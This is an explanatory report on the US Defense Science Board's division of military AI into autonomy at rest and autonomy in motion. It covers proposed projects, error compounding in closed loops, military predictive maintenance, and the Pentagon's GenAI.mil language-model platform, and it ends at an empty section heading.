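# Military AI on stored data and military AI in live, moving systems

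## Where the division comes from and what it says

The US Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) divides intelligent systems into two categories, autonomy at rest and autonomy in motion. Autonomy at rest operates only in software, like a program that drafts a day's air missions for a commander's staff. Autonomy in motion has a presence in the physical world, like a robot submarine that hunts for sea mines.

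The Board's definitions depend on whether a system has a physical presence, and they do not mention data. A common shorthand for the division, stored data against live, moving systems, is close to the Board's wording and classifies many systems the same way. But under the Board's wording, a program that never leaves a server is at rest even if it works on data that arrived a millisecond ago.

### Some basic terms

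The Board defines artificial intelligence (AI) as the ability of computer systems to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as perception, conversation and decision-making. An intelligent system applies AI to one problem or field, within a limited body of knowledge, and building one does not require solving the problem of general intelligence.

Much of today's AI consists of trained models. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, and training sets them. In a 2017 study, the Naval Research Advisory Committee, which advises the US Navy, used the example of a squad of Marines in a vehicle who must watch constantly for threats. The training set consists of pictures of people with labels such as children, refugees or men with guns. During training, the system gives an answer for each picture, a trainer compares the answer with the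 label, and the correction alters the system. In deployment, the system gives answers for new pictures without a trainer.

The Committee also described a Google system trained on photographs with human-written descriptions. It could name and locate the objects in a picture it had never seen and describe what they were doing, with a reported accuracy of 94 percent. Google published the code but not the training data, and the Committee concluded that the data were the valuable part.

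The Board allows for a machine that keeps learning during a mission, within set bounds, and for one that only carries out behaviours it learned beforehand. The second kind uses a frozen model, whose parameters stay the same during use. A model that keeps learning will come to behave in ways its original tests did not cover, which worried the Board.

The Board uses "automated" only for systems that follow fixed rules and permit no deviation. An autonomous system can put together different courses of action and choose among them to reach a goal, based on its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. For example, a machine that drops a mine at each of ten preset coordinates is automated, while one that is given the order to close a channel, works out where the mines should go and fills the gap when one is lost is autonomous.

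Autonomy in this sense comes from delegating a decision to an entity that has authority to act within specific boundaries. In the Board's study, that entity is a software algorithm. The Board adds that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense, so it sometimes prefers to speak of "autonomous capabilities".

Many military robots in 2016 did not meet this definition. The United States had more than 11,000 unmanned aircraft, about 40 percent of its military aircraft, but according to the Board, people operated the vast majority of its robots and unmanned vehicles by remote control. A drone that a pilot flies by radio is not an example of autonomy in motion, even though it moves.

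### The 2016 study

In November 2014 the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, the Pentagon's senior official for buying weapons, directed the Board to study autonomy. The Board was to identify the scientific, engineering and policy obstacles to using autonomy more widely in every domain of war. It is a federal advisory committee that independently advises the Secretary of Defense. Zenko, in *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*, credits it with guidance on new military technology since the late 1950s.

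Ruth David, a consultant, and Paul Nielsen, a retired Air Force major general at the Software Engineering Institute, led the work. The members came from universities, national laboratories and the armed forces, and from Amazon, Google, IBM, Boeing and Lockheed. They heard briefings from February to July 2015 and finished gathering information that August. The department cleared the report for publication on June 1, 2016.

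The Board spends most of the report arguing that the department must adopt autonomy faster, because the military value is large and rivals can buy much of the same technology on the open market. It divides autonomy into two categories in two sentences of the introduction, and only "in broad terms". Systems with autonomy at rest "operate virtually, in software", and include planning and expert advisory systems. Systems with autonomy in motion "have a presence in the physical world", and include robots and vehicles that steer themselves.

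The whole definition is two sentences long and comes with examples but no procedure for settling doubtful cases. That is reasonable for a brief orientation, but it makes real systems awkward to classify. The Board expects the department to use both kinds of AI, in collaboration with people.

The division was most likely meant to draw attention to software. Drones and robots were already well known in 2016, while the Board describes data analysis, web search, recommendation engines and forecasting as one of the "less well-known ways" in which autonomy was changing the world. Giving them their own category puts them on an equal footing with vehicles.

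The definition of autonomy at rest does not exclude software that changes something outside itself, such as a program that blocks a payment or cuts off a network connection. The phrase "at rest" can mislead because it suggests a system that only thinks. The Board groups the technologies underlying autonomy under four verbs: sense, think or decide, act, and team. Its entries for "act" all concern motion and manipulation (navigation, strength, dexterity, and the control of actuators), but software can act without any of these.

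### Amazon as the example

The Board chose Amazon as its example of a single organisation that uses both kinds of autonomy. Amazon started as an online bookseller, without shop staff who knew the tastes of regular customers, so it built a recommendation engine to do that job. This engine is the Board's example of autonomy at rest. It uses data such as earlier orders, searches, wish lists, returns and the contents of shopping carts to model how a customer buys and predict the next purchase. It then makes a suggestion, which the customer can ignore.

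Amazon uses autonomy in motion to handle physical goods. It packed books for shipment on what the Board calls a fully autonomous line, but its warehouses became a bottleneck as it sold a wider range of products. In 2012 it bought Kiva Systems, a maker of mobile warehouse robots. The robots move stock and rearrange it in anticipation of future orders, so software forecasts direct machines on the warehouse floor.

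The example is clear, but it is not a perfect fit for the Board's own terms. Nothing in the account of the packing line shows a machine choosing among courses of action, and a line that wraps each book to size could be following fixed rules, which would make it automated. It is also a gentle setting for autonomy. The Board itself points out that a company can arrange its surroundings to suit its machines and leave the hard cases to people, and that it seldom faces an intelligent opponent who is trying to defeat the technology. (One of the study's members worked for Amazon, which may help to explain the choice.)

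### Ten proposed projects

The military examples are more useful. The Board recommended ten demonstration projects that it thought the department could start immediately. It grouped them by mission and plotted them against six benefits of autonomy, such as faster decisions and less danger to troops, but did not label them as at rest or in motion. The labels in the last column below are this report's, based on the Board's definitions and project descriptions.

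| Project | What the Board proposed | Estimated cost | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cyber-attack warnings | Software takes a cue from a classified report and searches open sources for related signs, while disguising what it is looking for | $50 million over 3 years | At rest |
| 2. Onboard sensing | Software on an unmanned jet screens sensor data in flight and transmits only what matters to the mission | $80 million over 3 years | In motion |
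| 3. Seized media | Software extracts people, places and networks from captured phones and computers | $20–30 million over 2–3 years | At rest |
| 4. Spectrum management | Software shares out radio frequencies among sensors, radios and jammers as conditions change | $400 million over 5 years, plus $180 million over 3 | At rest |
| 5. Mine clearance at sea | Unmanned vessels find, identify and neutralise mines in one sortie | $60 million a year for 3 years | In motion |
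| 6. Automated cyber-response | Software generates ways to stop an attack, checks them against law and policy, and carries out permitted ones | $50 million a year for 2–3 years | At rest |
| 7. Offensive mining | A very large robot submarine releases smaller armed ones that wait for enemy ships | $60 million over 3 years | In motion |
| 8. Aircraft for small ground units | Ten or more unmanned aircraft organise themselves to scout, jam and strike for troops below | $40 million over 3 years | In motion |
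| 9. Predictive logistics | Software recommends supply plans for new missions from records of earlier ones | $10 million over 2 years | At rest |
| 10. Rapid-deployment logistics | Planning software works with a robotic warehouse that troops can relocate | $30 million over 3 years | Both |

That makes five projects at rest, four in motion and one that combines them. The software projects would cost about twice as much as the vehicles, but $580 million of that is for spectrum management. Without it, the vehicles would cost more. The classification of spectrum management is also one of the least certain in the table, because it is software but acts entirely through transmitters and jammers in the field.

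Onboard sensing is a doubtful case for a different reason. The Air Force already had software that combined data from several sensors at a ground station, and the Board reports that it automatically detected moving people and vehicles more than 90 percent of the time. The project would adapt similar tools to run on the aircraft. Much of the task, deciding which data deserve attention, stays the same, but the software changes category because it runs on an aircraft. The task itself may also change, since the Board expects an aircraft with this software to adjust what it collects in response to what it has just observed.

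The table also shows the limits of the stored-data shorthand. It fits seized media, where the phone is already in an analyst's hands, and predictive logistics, which learns from past missions. It does not fit the automated cyber-response, which would build on a defensive system called Tutelage. Tutelage has no physical presence beyond the computers it runs on, but it inspects live traffic. According to the Board, it was already inspecting more than three million packets (the small units in which data cross a network) every second on the department's unclassified network.

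### Who used the terms afterwards

The Secretary of the Navy commissioned the Naval study in July 2016, the month after the Board's report came out, and the final version of August 2017 uses both terms. The Naval Research Advisory Committee places autonomy at rest on ordinary computing devices such as laptops and servers, and associates autonomy in motion with robotics, where software produces the higher-order behaviour that people see. The study's main addition is that both categories are built from software that observes, orients itself, decides and acts.

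Its civilian example of autonomy at rest is the credit card company that monitors transactions for anomalies as they happen and automatically stops later payments. The Board had cited the same industry, giving figures of more than 1,200 transactions a second and a decision on fraud within 10 milliseconds. So the Navy's advisers, like the Board, used "at rest" to mean software without a robot attached, not stored data.

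The two bodies agree less about autonomy. The Naval committee counts everything from automation to AI as autonomous technology, including cruise control and an industrial robot of about 1937 that stacked materials in a pattern. The Board's rule about fixed instructions would probably exclude both. The two bodies therefore use the same terms but disagree about which systems belong in each category.

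The executive summary of the 2019 *Autonomous Horizons* volume by Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues uses neither term, although Greg Zacharias, the Air Force's chief scientist from 2015 to 2018, was a member of the Board's study. It describes autonomous systems by how they should behave, under the headings of proficiency, trust and flexibility. It also recommends common architectures in which a system can sense, think and, "if called upon", move or otherwise act on its surroundings. Under that approach, a planning program and a robot can share one basic design, though the planning program makes less use of the ability to act.

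The division has a narrow base: reports by two committees that advise one country's defence establishment. Each report carries a notice that its opinions are not necessarily official positions, so the terms appear there as advisers' vocabulary, not as doctrine. The reports are not evidence that other governments have adopted the division, or that police, border or intelligence agencies classify their systems this way.

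### Data at rest and data in motion

Information security has a similar pair of terms with a different meaning. Data at rest are stored on a disk, a phone or a backup tape, and data in motion, or in transit, are crossing a network. The terms describe where data need protection, whether or not any software makes decisions with them. Encrypting a disk guards against a thief who takes the laptop, while encrypting a connection guards against an eavesdropper on the network.

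A system and the data it handles can therefore have opposite labels under the two vocabularies. Tutelage is autonomy at rest, but it inspects data in motion. A robot submarine searching for mines is autonomy in motion, and the sonar signatures stored in its memory are data at rest, which its owners would want to encrypt in case an enemy captured the submarine.

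## Four properties that the division combines

The Defense Science Board assigns its two labels by physical presence alone, but the labels suggest more than that. "At rest" suggests a program that works through old records and gives its findings to an analyst with plenty of time to read them, while "in motion" suggests a machine that reacts to live sensor readings and acts before anyone can object. These two kinds of system differ in four separate ways.

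| Question | What "at rest" suggests | What "in motion" suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Is the input stored or live? | Stored | Live |
| Does the system's action change its next input? | No (open loop) | Yes (closed loop) |
| Does the output cause a physical effect directly, or only inform a person? | It informs a person | It causes the effect |
| How much time is there before the output takes effect? | Hours or days | Seconds or less |

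Two answers to each question make sixteen combinations, and the two labels describe only two of them. (Time is really a matter of degree, so the true number is larger.)

Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, similarly divided the word "autonomy", arguing that people use it for three independent things: the relationship between a machine and its human controller, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision it makes. A land mine and a toaster both work by a simple switch, and neither needs a person once it is on. They carry very different risks because they do different tasks, and a single scale of autonomy would hide that difference.

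The pairs of systems below are invented. The two systems in each pair give the same answer to three of the four questions.

### Stored or live input

Input is stored if the record was complete before the system started to run. Input is live if the system processes it as it arrives, while the situation it describes is still changing. The practical test is whether someone could run the system again tomorrow on exactly the same input. The age of the data does not matter, so a file that a sensor finished writing one minute ago counts as stored.

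Suppose a fixed camera overlooks a border road. One program counts the trucks in yesterday's recording and finishes at midnight. Another counts today's trucks as they pass and also finishes at midnight. In both cases an officer reads the total at seven the next morning. Neither program affects the traffic, neither causes anything to happen without the officer, and both finish seven hours before anyone uses the result.

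The program with the recording still has an advantage. If a truck is half hidden at 10:00, that program can use a clearer frame from 10:01, while the live program has only the frames received so far. The live program also has to handle a feed that stutters or drops out. If someone saves the feed, though, it becomes stored input for every later run.

### Open or closed loop

A system runs in a closed loop if its actions change the input it receives next, and in an open loop if they don't.

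A base might have a fixed camera whose images are too large for the available computer to process whole, so software examines them one section at a time. One program goes through the sections in a set order, while another chooses each section based on what it found in the last one. Both work on live images and alert the same guard, who has the same time to respond. Only the second program runs in a closed loop, although neither system moves. If it misses an intruder at the fence, it may switch to an empty car park and never examine the section that the intruder enters next.

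Systems that work on stored data usually run in an open loop, but not always. A program that searches an archive and picks each new file based on the last one cannot alter the files, but its mistakes affect which ones it reads. People can also close the loop, as when software recommends where to send patrols and then receives the patrols' reports.

A closed loop is almost unavoidable for robots. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that a robot's actions shape its own sensor data as it moves through its surroundings. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes feedback in its definition of AI that acts on the physical world. That is reasonable for a book about robots, but systems without a body can also have feedback, which the definition makes easy to forget.

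Control engineers also use "open loop" for a controller that carries out a plan without checking the results. Such a machine's body still changes what its sensors would record, but the controller does not use the readings.

### Advice or direct effect

An output has a direct physical effect if it makes something move, fire, open or shut without a further decision by a person, and it is advice if nothing happens until a person acts on it.

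Suppose two transport aircraft are due to drop supplies by parachute at noon. On each, a program reads live wind measurements and decides at 11:50 whether the drop is safe. On one aircraft, the program releases the pallet at noon. On the other, the program displays the same verdict to a crew member, who releases the pallet at noon. In both cases, ten minutes pass between the decision and the release, and the pallet does not change the wind. The difference is that the crew member can hold the pallet back after seeing people on the landing site.

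This difference is close to Scharre's account of human control, which uses the word "loop" in another sense. A person is in the loop if the machine waits for human input before it continues, on the loop if the person monitors the machine and can intervene, and out of the loop if the person cannot intervene. Advice always leaves a person in the loop, while a direct effect may leave a person on the loop or out of it, depending on whether the person has a way to stop the machine and time to use it.

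Some software fits neither category. A program that cuts off a network connection has no physical effect unless the connection controlled a machine. It still belongs with the direct effects when the concern is human control, because it acts without anyone's approval. But it may be closer to advice in how easily the damage can be repaired, since an administrator can often restore a connection, while nobody can undo a missile strike.

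### Time before the output takes effect

This property is the time between the system producing an output and that output changing something. That time ends when a person acts on the system's advice or, if the output has a direct effect, when the machinery responds.

Suppose two programs monitor the vibration of a base's generators and can shut down a generator if a bearing seems about to fail. Both display the decision on an engineer's screen, but one cuts the power after a second and the other after ten minutes. If the vibration comes from a lorry parked against the wall, the engineer has time to overrule the slower program but not the faster one.

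This interval is different from the speed of the computer. The Board's figure of 10 milliseconds for card fraud is the time the software takes to identify a suspect payment. A bank could then block the payment at once or queue it for a clerk. The Board also describes planning air operations, which in 2016 often took several days and included choosing targets, gathering intelligence and obtaining the commander's decision. Fraud detection and air planning software are both autonomy at rest, so the label alone gives little idea of how long people have.

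The time before an output takes effect can also vary widely within a single machine. Gammelli and colleagues give typical rates for the software on a four-rotor drone. It may update its map twice a second and its planned path ten times a second, while the flight controller makes about 200 corrections a second. A person could perhaps object to the path, at least if the drone is slow and has far to go, but nobody can review a correction that lasts five milliseconds. It therefore makes more sense to ask how much time a particular output allows than how much a whole system allows. Scharre similarly thinks it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task.

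### How a closed loop affects errors

Of the four properties, the closed loop has the most developed theory, and it makes the largest difference to what an error rate means.

In an open loop, errors simply add up. If a model labels 10,000 photographs from a captured phone and gets 1 percent of them wrong, it makes about 100 mistakes. A mistake on one photograph does not change the photographs that follow, so a test on similar photographs gives a fair idea of how the model will do.

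A closed loop can do better than this, because the system can observe its own mistakes and correct them. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes how a robot follows a planned path. At each time *t* the controller applies the command

u(t) = ū(t) − K(t) (x(t) − x̄(t)),

where ū is the planned command, x̄ is where the robot should be, x is where the sensors place it, and K sets the strength of the correction. On the planned path the difference is zero and the robot carries out the plan unchanged. If a gust pushes it to one side, the extra term pushes it back. Without that term the robot would continue to carry out commands meant for somewhere else.

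The benefit can be large. *ActOR* (2026) tested a humanoid robot on chores in a mock operating room. The closed-loop version of its software checked the results, retried failed steps and made new plans, while the open-loop version planned once. With no deliberate disturbance, the closed-loop version succeeded in 50 of 60 trials and the open-loop version in 28. When the researchers caused navigation errors, moved objects or spoiled the robot's grip, the successes fell to 31 and 5. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from retrying and how much from replanning, because the open-loop version did neither. It also tested only one robot in one room, though a machine that never checks its work would struggle in most settings.

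Feedback has limits, however. The path-following formula depends on an approximation that holds only near the planned path. After a large disturbance, the correction may require more force than the motors can produce or steer the robot into an obstacle. The closed-loop humanoid succeeded in 15 of 24 trials with navigation errors, but in only 5 of 18 with a spoiled grip.

Models that learn by imitation have a more specific weakness, because one mistake can lead to another. The usual method is behaviour cloning, in which developers record an expert's observations and actions, then train a model to predict the action from the observation. If the expert is a careful driver who stays in the middle of the lane, the recordings contain few views from the edge of the road. A model that drifts towards the edge has to act on a view that was rare or absent in its training, so it is more likely to make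 another mistake and drift further. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) calls this a sequential distribution shift. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use, and here the model's own actions produce it.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how bad this can get. Let *e* be the probability that the model chooses a different action from the expert, measured in the situations that the expert encounters. Suppose the task lasts *T* steps and each step carries a penalty between 0 (nothing wrong) and 1 (as bad as a step can be). If mistakes had no influence on later inputs, the model's expected total penalty would exceed the expert's by at most *Te*. In a closed loop, the excess can grow as *T*²*e*.

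*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. The model makes its first mistake at step *t* with probability *e*(1 − *e*)^(*t*−1), since it must first complete *t* − 1 steps without one. Suppose it never recovers and incurs the maximum cost of 1 at each of the *T* − *t* + 1 steps from *t* onward. Multiplying the probability by the total cost of those steps and summing over all values of *t* gives an expected cost of at most *T*²*e*. The expected cost also cannot exceed *T*, because each of the *T* steps costs at most 1.

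With an error rate of *e* = 0.001 and a task of 100 steps, the expected number of extra bad steps is at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 if errors do not affect later inputs. In a closed loop, where they do, it can be up to 100² × 0.001 = 10.

| Steps (*T*) | Errors do not affect later inputs (*Te*) | Lost for good after the first mistake | Ross and Bagnell's upper limit (*T*²*e*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
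| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

The results are more uneven than the averages suggest. In the 100-step task, about 90 percent of runs contain no mistakes. In the other 10 percent, the model goes wrong about halfway through, on average, and fails every step after that. Someone who watched five runs would probably see no mistakes.

The *T*²*e* figure is a worst-case bound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of *T*, so nobody can improve the bound in general. But in many tasks the extra cost grows more slowly. Suppose that an expert who took over after any single mistake could recover at an extra cost of at most *u*, and that the model's error rate is still *e* in the situations its own actions lead to. The extra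 cost is then at most *uTe*. If *u* is 3, the extra cost of the 100-step task is at most 0.3.

The second condition is the hard one, and Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to meet it. Developers let the partly trained model act, record the situations it gets into, and ask the expert what to do in each. They add the answers to the training data, retrain the model and repeat. The team's experiments covered two video games and a handwriting task, and the method performed well compared with earlier methods. According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), it is now a standard way to reduce compounding errors. However, it needs an expert who is available to answer, which is harder to arrange for a battle than for a racing game. It also cannot help where recovery is impossible, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* concludes that in the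 worst case such methods do no better than behaviour cloning.

Errors can also grow faster than *T*². Ross and Bagnell's error rate measures how often the model's action differs from the expert's. That works for a choice between left and right, but not for a steering angle, which almost never matches exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which a small deviation grows exponentially with the number of steps, up to a ceiling. Like the *T*² result, the example shows that such growth is possible but not how common it is.

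All of this can happen without a robot. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous answer. With the same error rate of one in a thousand, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 items, compared with 0.1 if the program always received the correct previous item.

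The result is also limited to models that copy an expert. Many military machines steer by formulas like the path-following one above, which engineers analyse by other means. The mechanism still applies to other trained models, because in a closed loop a system's own mistakes can take it into situations that its developers never covered.

### The case for stricter treatment of moving systems

The four properties make it possible to state an argument that often stays implicit when people divide AI into systems at rest and systems in motion. It holds that moving systems need stricter testing and closer human control than software that stays on a server, for three reasons:

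1. **Tests on records predict their behaviour less well.** This premise depends on the closed loop, since a recording cannot show what the sensors would have picked up if the system had acted differently. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, found that earlier methods for household robots did much worse once a simulated user reacted to the robot, and some created more work than they saved.
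2. **Their errors are harder to catch and undo.** This premise depends mainly on direct physical effects. The Board adds that an autonomous system may spend periods with little or no communication, when nobody can notice a deviation and correct it.
3. **People have less time to intervene.** This premise depends on the interval before an output takes effect.

All three premises are about feedback, effects and time, and motion is only a rough sign of these. Guards can usually stop a slow warehouse robot by pressing a button, but a program that cuts off network connections within milliseconds may act before they can stop it.

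## Systems that work on stored data

Software that works on stored data usually has all the properties that the phrase "at rest" suggests, so the three reasons for treating moving machines more strictly apply to it only weakly. Its weaknesses come mostly from faulty records and from people who trust the output too much or too little.

### Predictive maintenance

The US military spends nearly $90 billion a year maintaining its weapon systems. It can repair a part after it breaks (reactive maintenance), replace it on a fixed schedule (preventive maintenance), or use data to estimate when it will fail and replace it shortly before then (predictive maintenance).

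The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) uses a vehicle tyre to explain the three methods. A tyre that fails at speed can damage the suspension and injure people. Changing every tyre after 30,000 miles or three years avoids many such failures but also wastes good tyres. A predictive system combines sensor readings with the history of earlier tyres to find a better time to change each tyre.

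For a helicopter gearbox, the process might run as follows:

1. Sensors record the gearbox's vibration and temperature during each flight.
2. After landing, a mechanic copies the log to a portable computer and sends it for analysis.
3. Analysts match the logs of many helicopters with repair records, which show when each gearbox came out and what was wrong with it.
4. Developers use these pairs to train a failure model. From a new log, it estimates the probability that a gearbox will fail within, say, the next 50 flying hours.
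5. If the probability is above a set threshold, the software sends an alert.
6. A supervisor reads the alert and issues a work order, which assigns a mechanic, a time and perhaps a spare part.

The repair records serve the same purpose as the labels on the Marines' photographs, because the model can learn what a failing gearbox looks like only from what mechanics wrote down about earlier ones. GAO notes that predictive maintenance does not always need AI. A fixed limit on vibration can also trigger an alert, though the Defense Science Board would call such a system automated, not autonomous.

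### What an alert means

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 gearboxes and 20 of them are about to fail. The model catches 80 percent of the failing ones and gives a false alarm for 5 percent of the sound ones. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to fail | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 alerts are correct, about one in four. The false alarm rate is low, but there are 49 sound gearboxes for every failing one, so even a small share of the sound ones outnumbers the real failures.

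The alert is still valuable because it raises the estimated chance that a gearbox is about to fail from 2 percent to about 25 percent. That is high enough that the mechanic should normally inspect the gearbox, but not high enough to justify replacing it at once. If an inspection takes two hours and reliably finds the fault, and a replacement takes ten, then inspecting all 65 gearboxes and replacing the 16 bad ones takes 290 hours. Replacing all 65 without inspection would take 650 hours and use 49 extra gearboxes.

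When no inspection can reveal the fault, replacing the part early makes sense if a failure would cost more than about four times as much as the replacement, because only one alert in four is correct. A helicopter's main rotor gearbox easily meets that condition, but a cabin light probably does not.

The mechanic should also record what the inspection found so that the developers can learn which alerts were false. A gearbox without an alert still needs its scheduled checks, because the model misses four of the 20 failures. Officials told GAO that it was especially important to keep doing preventive maintenance on safety-critical parts.

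Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the model misses more failures. If it now catches 60 percent of the failing gearboxes and gives false alarms for 1 percent of the sound ones, it produces about 22 alerts, and 12 of them are correct. Mechanics would find these alerts more convincing, but eight gearboxes would fail without warning instead of four.

The share of correct alerts also depends on how many gearboxes in the fleet are failing. With the original threshold and only two failing gearboxes in 1,000, about 3 percent of alerts would be correct, even though the model is no worse. This makes it hard to judge one airline's claim, reported by GAO, that more than 95 percent of its maintenance prompts are valid. In the fleet above, a model that caught 80 percent of failures could reach that figure only if it raised less than one false alarm per 1,000 sound gearboxes. The airline may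 have a better model, more worn parts, or a looser definition of "valid".

### What the armed forces have achieved

The Pentagon issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002 and told the services to begin using it in 2007. GAO found that by June 2022 the services had not fully adopted it on any of the weapon systems in its review, which excluded drones and the F-35 fighter. The Army had equipped all its Apache and Black Hawk helicopters with the technology, but no service regularly replaced parts based on a forecast.

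Some of the obstacles were shortages of parts, computers and bandwidth, which had little to do with the models. The Air Force had no additional spares for replacing parts on its KC-135 tankers before they broke. The Army had too few portable computers to copy the logs. The Navy had increased some sensor readings from one an hour to one a second, which is 3,600 times as much data, but its ships had limited bandwidth to send data ashore.

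Crews also doubted the forecasts. In the Navy's first trial aboard a ship, sailors did not act on the prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. For a second trial on the same ship, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on more of the prompts. Because the Navy made both changes together, the trial does not show which mattered more.

The services still reported benefits. The Army credited predictive maintenance with preventing four serious aircraft accidents, and the Navy credited it with preventing an estimated 29 emergency helicopter landings. In 2019 the Navy also introduced a predictive tool for fighter pilots' "physiological episodes", in which lack of oxygen, loss of cabin pressure or similar causes impair a pilot's performance. It said these episodes then fell by about 80 percent.

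These figures are hard to verify, because counting avoided accidents requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. Once a mechanic replaces a part, that part can no longer fail in flight, and only examining it can show whether the alert was right. When mechanics act on an alert, they also remove a possible failure from the records that developers will use to train the next model, so even this system has a slow closed loop.

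The savings are also hard to compare. The Army reported that it avoided $24 million in costs on Chinook helicopters and moved 6,237 maintenance hours to more important work. For Black Hawks, it reported about nine times as much in avoided costs, $215 million, but moved fewer hours, 5,324. Labour cannot explain that difference, and the totals probably depend heavily on which other costs the Army counted as avoided. Army officials told GAO that they lacked the metrics and historical data to prove that predictive maintenance had caused the improvements in their aircraft.

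GAO made 16 recommendations and by January 2026 had closed nine as implemented, including all four recommendations that a service put one body in charge. Of the eight recommendations to set metrics and monitor results, it had closed only the Navy's two, after the Navy built a dashboard and required annual reports. The Army, Air Force and Marine Corps recommendations remained open, leaving most of the services without an agreed way to tell whether predictive maintenance works, more than two decades after the first policy. The Army expected to have its first formal predictive maintenance programmes in fiscal year 2027.

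### Documents and captured devices

Maintenance logs are regular columns of numbers, but a captured phone may hold photographs, voice messages and unfinished notes in several languages. Software has to convert these into a common form before it can compare them.

The Defense Science Board proposed a system for analyzing seized data in 2016, as the third of its ten projects. Special operations troops were routinely seizing terabytes of data on computers, tablets and phones. The information had to reach analysts within hours or days to be useful against terrorist groups. Existing operations extracted only what people could search directly, such as text and metadata (details about a file, like its date or author), and left the images, video and audio unused.

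The Board wanted to combine commercial tools for speech recognition, translation, summarisation and image analysis. A new program would use their output to draw a social network graph, a diagram that shows people as points and their connections as lines, with notes from the files about those people. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Special Operations Command would build a prototype using historical data, seized media and commercial sources.

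Errors can build up along such a chain. Suppose a voice message goes through speech recognition, translation and a program that matches names, and each is right 95 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be right for about 86 percent of messages. Mistakes in matching names are especially harmful. If the program treats two men with the same name as one person, it gives each the other's contacts, and every later search repeats the mistake. A correct graph can also mislead, because a line between two people shows only that they were in contact, so a taxi driver with hundreds of customers in his phone may look like an organiser.

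Work on stored data can also be rushed. The Board wanted the findings to guide further strikes while an operation was still under way. An analyst might have much less time to check a name than one writing a history of the group. The next raid would also bring in more phones, many of them from people already singled out using the graph.

Armed forces use similar methods on their own paperwork. In June 2026, the Pentagon moved GAMECHANGER, its search tool for policy documents, to GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial language models.

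### Language models on military files

A search tool returns documents for a person to read, while a language model writes an answer. Developers train the model on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making these predictions repeatedly. A user can attach files to a question, or software can find relevant passages and add them automatically, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The passages make a correct answer more likely, but the model can still misread them. It can also fill a gap with something plausible but false, which is commonly called a hallucination.

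GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*, military versions of ChatGPT and Grok followed on August 31, 2026. Both are approved to handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The department intends the ChatGPT version for planning, policy, logistics and administrative work that involves many documents.

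The platform has grown quickly, although the published figures are hard to reconcile. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, said that more than 1.6 million people had used the platform in its first six months and had entered "tens of millions" of prompts. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI every day. Even 100 million prompts would average only about 60 per person over six months, so most of the platform's users cannot have used GenAI.mil daily for long. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a still higher figure from a senior official in September. All these figures come from the department, and they measure use, not the quality of the answers.

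Users can also build "agents" on the platform. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* describes these as assistants for a single task, which users set up in plain English without writing code. They can be much simpler than what is usually called an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps with software tools. Most of the hundreds of thousands of agents the department counts may therefore be saved instructions for routine jobs.

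Staff Sgt. Star is the Army's AI assistant for recruiters. MeriTalk reports that it draws on a selected set of approved Army procedures and system guidance. A recruiter can ask which waiver an applicant needs and how to process it, without searching the manuals or interrupting a senior colleague. The narrow scope helps with accuracy because someone has chosen the documents and an expert can check answers against them. Answers from a general chatbot are much harder to check because they can be about anything.

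### Who measured the time savings

The most specific claims come from Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force. He told a conference that his team and soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had built an agent that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another of the team's tools, built for the White House's World Cup task force, cut the time for a short incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. MeriTalk attributes both figures to Hetrick, whose team made the tools.

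Other claims have weaker support. Fortune (2026) quotes Michael saying that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200 hours of staff time, but he was giving an illustration, not describing a trial. Jacob Glassman, another Pentagon official, told a short-staffed team to use GenAI.mil for a report that Congress required. About a week later, the team told him it was their best in five years. As DefenseScoop (2026) notes, he did not identify the report, and the praise came from the people who had produced it.

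None of these figures was measured independently. The savings may well be real, since language models draft and summarise quickly, but a fair measurement would also count the time people spend checking the results and fixing mistakes. The incident-report tool, for example, saves 18.5 minutes per report. With an invented checking time of five minutes per report, the saving drops to 13.5 minutes. If one report in 100, also an invented figure, still contains an error that takes up 15 hours of other people's time, that removes another nine minutes on average. The remaining 4.5 minutes would still make the tool worthwhile, but much less so than the original figure suggests.

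According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, some users praised GenAI.mil for writing memos, making slides and drafting award nominations, while others doubted that it could do much beyond office work.

### How these systems fail

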